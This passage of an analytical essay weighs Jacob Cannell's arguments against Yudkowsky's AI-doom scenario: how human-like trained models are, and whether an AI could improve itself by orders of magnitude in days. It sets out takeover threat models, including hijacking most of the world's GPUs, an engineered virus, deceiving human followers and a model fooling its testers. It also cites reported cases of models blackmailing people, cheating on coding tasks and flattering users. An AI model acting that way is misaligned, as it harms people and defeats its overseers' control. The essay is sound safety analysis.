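Pope reaches a similar conclusion without relying on distillation alone. He argues that few learning processes work well enough to produce a powerful mind, so the minds we could build soon occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Researchers who were only looking for something good at language arrived at a method much like the brain's, which uses a great deal of prediction and a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) to steer it. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers while allowing it to vary in only 40 independent ways. That suggests training leaves less room for variety than a network's size would indicate, but it doesn't show that the result is close to a human mind. Pope, like Cannell,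 bases that claim on the human text in the training data.

Cannell claims to have defeated the argument that AI will be unaligned by default, meaning that its goals will conflict with ours unless someone solves a very hard technical problem. He doesn't conclude from this that AI will be safe by default.

### How far the likeness goes

Several readers doubted that predicting human text requires thinking as humans do. Modelling the thought that produced a text is one way to predict it, but there may be others, and a system can reproduce an error without the thinking that led to it. Cannell answered that every story or essay on the internet passed through someone's mind word by word. That text is an incomplete record of human thought, but he thinks a model with enough of it can fill the gaps, just as an image can be reconstructed from a small fraction of its pixels. The analogy is weak, because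 reconstructing an image doesn't reveal how the camera worked.

Errors that a model could not have copied are a more useful test. One commenter had trained a small language model to play chess by imitating a session in the programming language Python. A real Python session always records the pieces' positions correctly, so a perfect imitation would too. But the model lost track of the pieces after an unusual move or too many moves, much like a person who isn't paying attention. This is some evidence for Cannell's view, though any system with a limited memory might fail in the same way.

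The same commenter thought other failures were extremely unlike ours, such as the bizarre behaviour that certain odd strings of characters had set off in GPT models. Another reader compared the models to a realistic painted statue, which looks human until you scratch the paint. GPT-4 also had trouble picturing objects in three dimensions, which small children find easy. These cases show that the models copy the human mind only in part, as Cannell had said. They matter for safety only if a powerful AI would behave strangely in other conditions too.

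The objection about values is more serious. A commenter accepted that the easiest way to predict human text is to simulate a human mind, but pointed out that being able to state human values and act on them is "a capability, not a constraint". Users had already found prompts that made chatbots behave in ways their makers had tried to prevent. Cannell did not answer this directly, and he largely concedes it in his own caveat. A model trained on many people's writing can imitate a murderer as well as a nurse, and distillation alone doesn't determine which one it will act like when the stakes are high.

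That commenter also thought an AI's situation would make it alien even if its mind were like ours. Someone who could send a perfect copy of themselves over the internet, and easily make more, would soon think very differently from the rest of us. We prevent a good deal of terrorism because attackers can be caught and usually care about their own safety, but neither may be true of a program with spare copies. Cannell replied only that AI built with deep learning would be human-like. That doesn't answer the objection, because even an exact copy of a human mind would be in this situation.

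### Training on success instead of text

In 2023, a commenter objected that there was no reason to assume most training data would keep coming from people. Developers could generate unlimited correct arithmetic, for example, and a model that learned to do many things humans can't would probably become less like the human mind. This objection has become much more important since then.

Until recently, according to Epoch AI, most language models received about a hundred times as much computation in pre-training, when they learn to predict text, as in the later stages that shape their behaviour. From about September 2024, new techniques made it worthwhile to expand those later stages. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way. By one estimate, developers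 could increase the computation for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months if the computation for pre-training stayed the same. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. Even so, Pope's description of training as mostly prediction with a little reinforcement fits the leading models less well than it did in 2023.

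In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published six kinds of incident as evidence that AIs have alien drives, including models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users to excess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that all of these behaviours are distinctly human, and rare. (Erdil had shared the prize for checking Cannell's work on efficiency.) They are right that none of this behaviour requires an alien mind. But people have done nearly everything, so a theory of "human drives" can explain almost any misconduct, which exposes it to the same charge of unfalsifiability that they bring against Yudkowsky. A superintelligence that blackmails people would also be no less dangerous for having learned it from us.

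Barnett and colleagues also reject Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. Natural selection could change only our genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is closer to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. In their view, you do get what you train for. If so, what the training rewards matters a great deal, and Pope admits that developers often don't know exactly what their reward systems favour. Cannell's distillation argument covers only what a model learns from human text, so it gives no reason to expect that goals acquired through rewards will be human ones.

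## Could an AI improve itself by many orders of magnitude in days?

An AI with goals of its own would be far more dangerous if it could become vastly more capable before anyone had time to react. Cannell thinks this is possible but unlikely. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he measures an agent's intelligence by how much information its possible actions carry about the future state of the world, and argues that this power always has to be paid for in computation. The smaller of two products then limits an AI's total intelligence:

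- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars

A fast takeoff requires both products to rise by several orders of magnitude within days. The AI could seize more existing chips, invent much better hardware, or find much better software.

### Every GPU in the world for a week

New chips take months or years to make, so an AI in a hurry has to use existing ones. From Nvidia's revenue and a price of about $27,000 per GPU, Cannell worked out that the company made a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year in 2023. They lose their value within a few years, so the world had fewer than a million. Each performs about 10^15 FLOP a second:

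10^6 GPUs × 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 10^26 FLOP a day

At 10^21 FLOP per second, a week of computing provides 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Cannell assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better network or learning method and then training a successor from scratch. He estimates that training a human-level AI on GPUs takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, somewhat above his figure for the brain because GPUs are slow at moving data, and supposes that each further level needs ten times as much compute as the last. If human level needs 10^26 FLOP, the next level takes more than 11 days. If it needs only 10^24, the first two levels beyond it take about 30 hours in total, and the third takes about 11 more days. Cannell rounds this up to "perhaps 3 levels" in a week, which would mean a thousand times, rather than a million times, the training compute of a human-level AI.

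He thinks even this would require an unlikely combination of circumstances. The AI would need the money or hacking skill to control most of the world's GPUs. Only about a tenth were available to rent, and renting them all would have cost about $20 million a day. Its design would have to be far ahead of its rivals', and training to human level would have to take 10^24 FLOP or less. Training spread across the planet would also have to work about as well as training in one place. Otherwise the useful compute would fall by a factor of 10 to 100, and each cycle would take that much longer.

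Ten times as many chips would add one level, and needing ten times as much compute for human-level training would remove one. The table shows how many levels above human could be trained in a week, ignoring the small amount of compute needed for the earlier levels.

| World stock, in GPUs of the 2023 kind | Human level at 10^24 FLOP | At 10^26 | At 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Cannell's figure) | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
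| 10 million | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 million | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Chipmakers now produce millions of high-end chips a year, so ten million is probably a conservative figure for late 2026. But the column with the lowest training compute now looks wrong for present methods, since GPT-4 used far more and still fell short of human level. The biggest models of 2026 probably used about 10^27 FLOP. The extra chips and the extra training compute roughly cancel out, so a week is still enough for about one or two levels. Cannell's bound has therefore held up better than his 2023 claim that scaling training to 10^27 FLOP was not really feasible any time soon.

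The bound's weak point is its assumption that every improvement needs a new and much larger training run. A commenter expected automated researchers to make large runs only rarely, and mostly to adjust and combine existing models. Cannell replied that large runs were the only way such models could gain lasting knowledge, because GPUs speed up training far more than they speed up a model's thinking. The commenter seems to have been closer to the truth, because companies have since made large gains by further training existing models, as with GPT-5.

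Cannell's calculation of the bound also leaves out improvements in software. If each redesign made training ten times more efficient, each level would need no more compute than the one before, and his million GPUs could train six levels in a week even if human-level training took 10^26 FLOP. So the number of chips limits a takeoff only if software can't improve that quickly.

### Nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology gives the AI both a better computer and a weapon, and Cannell mainly addresses the computer. Living cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least energy possible, so he thinks artificial machines of the same size could not do much better. The most workable machines would closely resemble biology, and the best computer they could build would amount to a million brains in vats. These brains would use less energy but run more slowly, and they would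 take years or decades to train, so they would be useless for a takeoff in days.

This is a reasonable argument against a sudden gain in FLOP per joule, but it doesn't cover the other factors in his formula. A machine no more efficient than a bacterium could still be important if it copied itself quickly. Twenty doublings would turn one machine into about a million, so the AI would have more hardware, even if it wasn't better hardware. Cannell would have to answer that such machines could not build fast computers, or could not exist at all. He does call nanotechnology "probably mostly a pipe dream", but the efficiency of cells doesn't establish that. One reader who agreed with most of the post thought an AI would do better to speed up the production of GPUs, which are already close to nanotechnology.

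Energy efficiency matters even less for a weapon. As a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out, nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they are far less efficient than an antimatter bomb would be. Cannell accepts that an AI might kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, but he leaves this outside his argument because it isn't part of Yudkowsky's model. He also expects people to be very hard to kill this way, mostly because biology is so efficient. Another commenter answered that viruses evolved to spread, which often means keeping their hosts alive, so natural viruses are poor evidence of how deadly a designed one could be. Cannell later agreed that a hostile AI trying to kill many people would be more likely to use biotechnology than Drexler's machines.

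### A leap in software

Cannell thinks evolution spent hundreds of millions of years searching thoroughly for better ways to think, and kept arriving at the general learning method that AI researchers later rediscovered. A design better by many orders of magnitude would have to be general yet very unlike anything evolution tried, and it would have to run well on chips that manufacturers increasingly build for today's methods.

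Cannell gives the history of video games as an example. Programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware, and no programmer, however clever, will make a modern game engine run on an Atari. One reader objected that studios try to save programmers' time and put little effort into saving computation. But the same reader guessed that unlimited spending could cut the computing power a large modern game needs by at least half, which is far short of a millionfold reduction.

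The argument from evolution is weaker than the one from games. The reader who preferred GPUs to nanotechnology observed that evolution could only try designs made of slow cells, so it may have missed methods that depend on long chains of fast steps. He still thought there was about an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky was wrong about a millionfold advantage, because recent experience suggested that the brain's methods of recognising patterns can't be made much more efficient.

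Yudkowsky's example of a leap is AlphaZero, which overtook human Go players after about a day. Cannell answers that it had used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. He also thinks Go is so simple that a small, fast network can master it, so most of a human brain is wasted on the game. Real-world tasks, in his view, benefit from a very large network. A critic replied that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game. Cannell said that one processor core can simulate Dota 2, and suggested driving as a better test. His explanation is plausible, but it could fit almost any result, since he can call a task simple once a machine has mastered it.

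Another reader asked why software could not build further on whatever made Einstein smarter than an average person, since their brains use about the same amount of computation. Cannell thinks fame exaggerates such differences and that human ability levels off near the top. Some 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no evidence that any of them was ten times as capable as John von Neumann. This shows at most how far variation in human genes and upbringing can raise ability, and a programmer could make changes to software that genes and upbringing cannot make to a brain.

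A critic complained that Cannell at least tries to show that much better hardware cannot exist, but does not try to show the same for software. Cannell agreed that his software argument was "softer and less quantitative", but said that his record of predictions supported it. The softness of this argument is a serious weakness, because he had already conceded that the main disagreement might be over how much software can be improved. The argument is also hard to check, because Cannell said he could not publish all his evidence without helping people build AGI. He wrote that he had found ways to gain "perhaps a few OOM" (orders of magnitude), though he expected AI to need most of that just to reach human level. An acquaintance replied that Cannell knew of at least one possible source of a sudden jump and had left it out to protect intellectual property.

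### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Byrnes, who shared the prize for checking Cannell's energy calculations, made the opposite case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He agrees with Cannell that the human cortex is essentially one general learning algorithm, but he thinks nobody has discovered how it works and that language models lack it. He argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design fits in our small genome and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. He expects that once someone finds it, training a human-level AI will need about one gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of work. He thinks the takeoff would be sudden even if the AI never improved its own design.

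If the comparison is with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, a thousandth of the training compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A company with 10,000 of Cannell's GPUs could do that much computation in about half an hour and could climb two levels above human in under three days, without renting or hacking anything. Cannell's bound would then offer no protection. The figure isn't absurd, since over a 30-year life it comes to about 2 × 10^13 FLOP a second, near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith found plausible for the brain. But Byrnes bases the figure largely on his own views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in that essay.

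One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but answers that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, take a long time to arrive. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be hard to find and still look elegant in hindsight, and he thinks the same may be true of the algorithm. He expects language models to be only a helpful tool in the search. If they find the algorithm themselves, the world will have had powerful AI for some time before the jump, and will be better prepared than he fears.

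### Why not use a bigger computer?

Habryka objected that an AI doesn't need an efficient brain if it can build one the size of a factory. The obstacle to building a single giant mind is training. A commenter assumed that human-level training takes 10^28 FLOP and that a network 10,000 times larger also needs 10,000 times more data. Training compute then rises by a factor of 10^8, to 10^36 FLOP, far more than humanity had performed in its entire history. Even if human-level training takes only 10^26 FLOP, the larger network would need 10^34.

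It would be much easier to run many copies of an ordinary AI. Byrnes pointed out that if a machine matched a person and used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell largely agreed, accepting that energy is not a tight limit on the first human-level AIs, though he thinks it would be for a superintelligence. By his figures, all the world's power, a little under 5 terawatts, could run 250 million AIs that used 20 kilowatts each.

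Cannell argues that the supply of chips limits how many copies of an AI can run. In 2023 he estimated that renting enough GPUs for one human-level agent would cost about $20,000 a year. That would make an AI perhaps ten times cheaper than a programmer but no cheaper than low-paid labour, and he expected demand to push up the price of GPUs immediately. This is a good argument against expecting hundreds of millions of AIs within a week, but a poor one over ten years, because companies can build more chip factories.

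### Does doom need a fast takeoff?

Cannell's calculation that a takeover needs 10 billion brains' worth of computing matters less than it seems to. When Habryka said that 10 million would probably be enough, Cannell explained that he had been estimating the intellectual work needed to invent a new kind of computer, and that taking over the world "would probably require less". Byrnes went further and observed that Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain. They also had millions of followers, whom an AI would have to recruit, pay or deceive, but persuading people depends on skill and opportunity and very little on FLOP per joule.

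Habryka also read Yudkowsky differently, as saying that the explosive growth would more likely come after the AI had killed nearly everyone and nobody was left to interfere. If so, the danger remains even if an AI can't gain six orders of magnitude in a week. An AI would still need people to run the power stations and chip factories, which gives it a reason to keep us alive. But Byrnes thinks an AI with a few robots and its own solar panels could rebuild industry over decades, growing brains in vats if chips proved too hard to make. Cannell objects that such brains take years to train, but that would not stop an AI that is willing to wait.

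Cannell says speed still matters because in a sudden takeoff humanity gets only one attempt and can't learn from its failures. His main hope for safety is to test new AIs in simulated worlds, as governments now test nuclear weapons in simulations, and this testing takes time. He also argues that each year without a takeoff makes a later one harder, because people with good AI tools are harder to overpower. A commenter doubted this, because a world that depends on connected machines may be easier for a hostile AI to seize.

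Gradual progress can also bring sudden danger. If each model is slightly better than the last, one will be the first that can fool its testers, even without a large jump on any benchmark.

### Takeoff speed since 2023

Habryka offered Cannell a $1,000 bet, at even odds, that computing power per dollar would double at least every three years for the next six years. Cannell wanted to settle first which chips and prices would count, and they never made the bet. He later said that his prediction had been about Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, and that he expected some progress in computing per dollar even after it ended. He also said he probably should have accepted a narrow version, because Nvidia's new H100 was faster than its predecessor but cost proportionately more. One chip is weak evidence about a six-year trend. In a more recent forecast, the price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP falls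 from $200,000 to $30,000 in five years, which means computing per dollar doubles every 22 months. Habryka would win the bet at that rate, but a millionfold gain would still take more than 36 years.

Software has improved faster than Cannell expected. In 2023 he wrote that essentially all recent progress had come from hardware, and he dismissed most attempts to measure the contribution of better methods. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving to newer training methods, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. But that saving is only one order of magnitude, and it took many months.

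The leading laboratories now use AI heavily in their own research, which was supposed to start the self-improvement loop. So far models have improved step by step, and none has jumped from human to vastly superhuman ability in days. This is evidence for Cannell, but people still choose many of the experiments and judge the results, so the loop has not yet run without them. Automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and the most important unknown now is how far they could get with a fixed supply.

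Many of Cannell's critics expect something between his view and Yudkowsky's. One thought software alone could improve AI by one to three orders of magnitude before further gains required slow hardware improvements, and feared a hundredfold gain within 6 to 12 months. Cannell largely agreed with another commenter's account of how the process would start, in which a company builds AI researchers as good as its staff and has them design their successors, but he disagreed about the need for large training runs. He prefers the forecast from the economist David Roodman's model of long-run growth, in which the world economy accelerates without limit around 2047 and becomes strange well before that. A hundredfold gain in a year would be far slower than Yudkowsky's foom, but it would leave governments and safety researchers perhaps only one or two budget cycles to respond.
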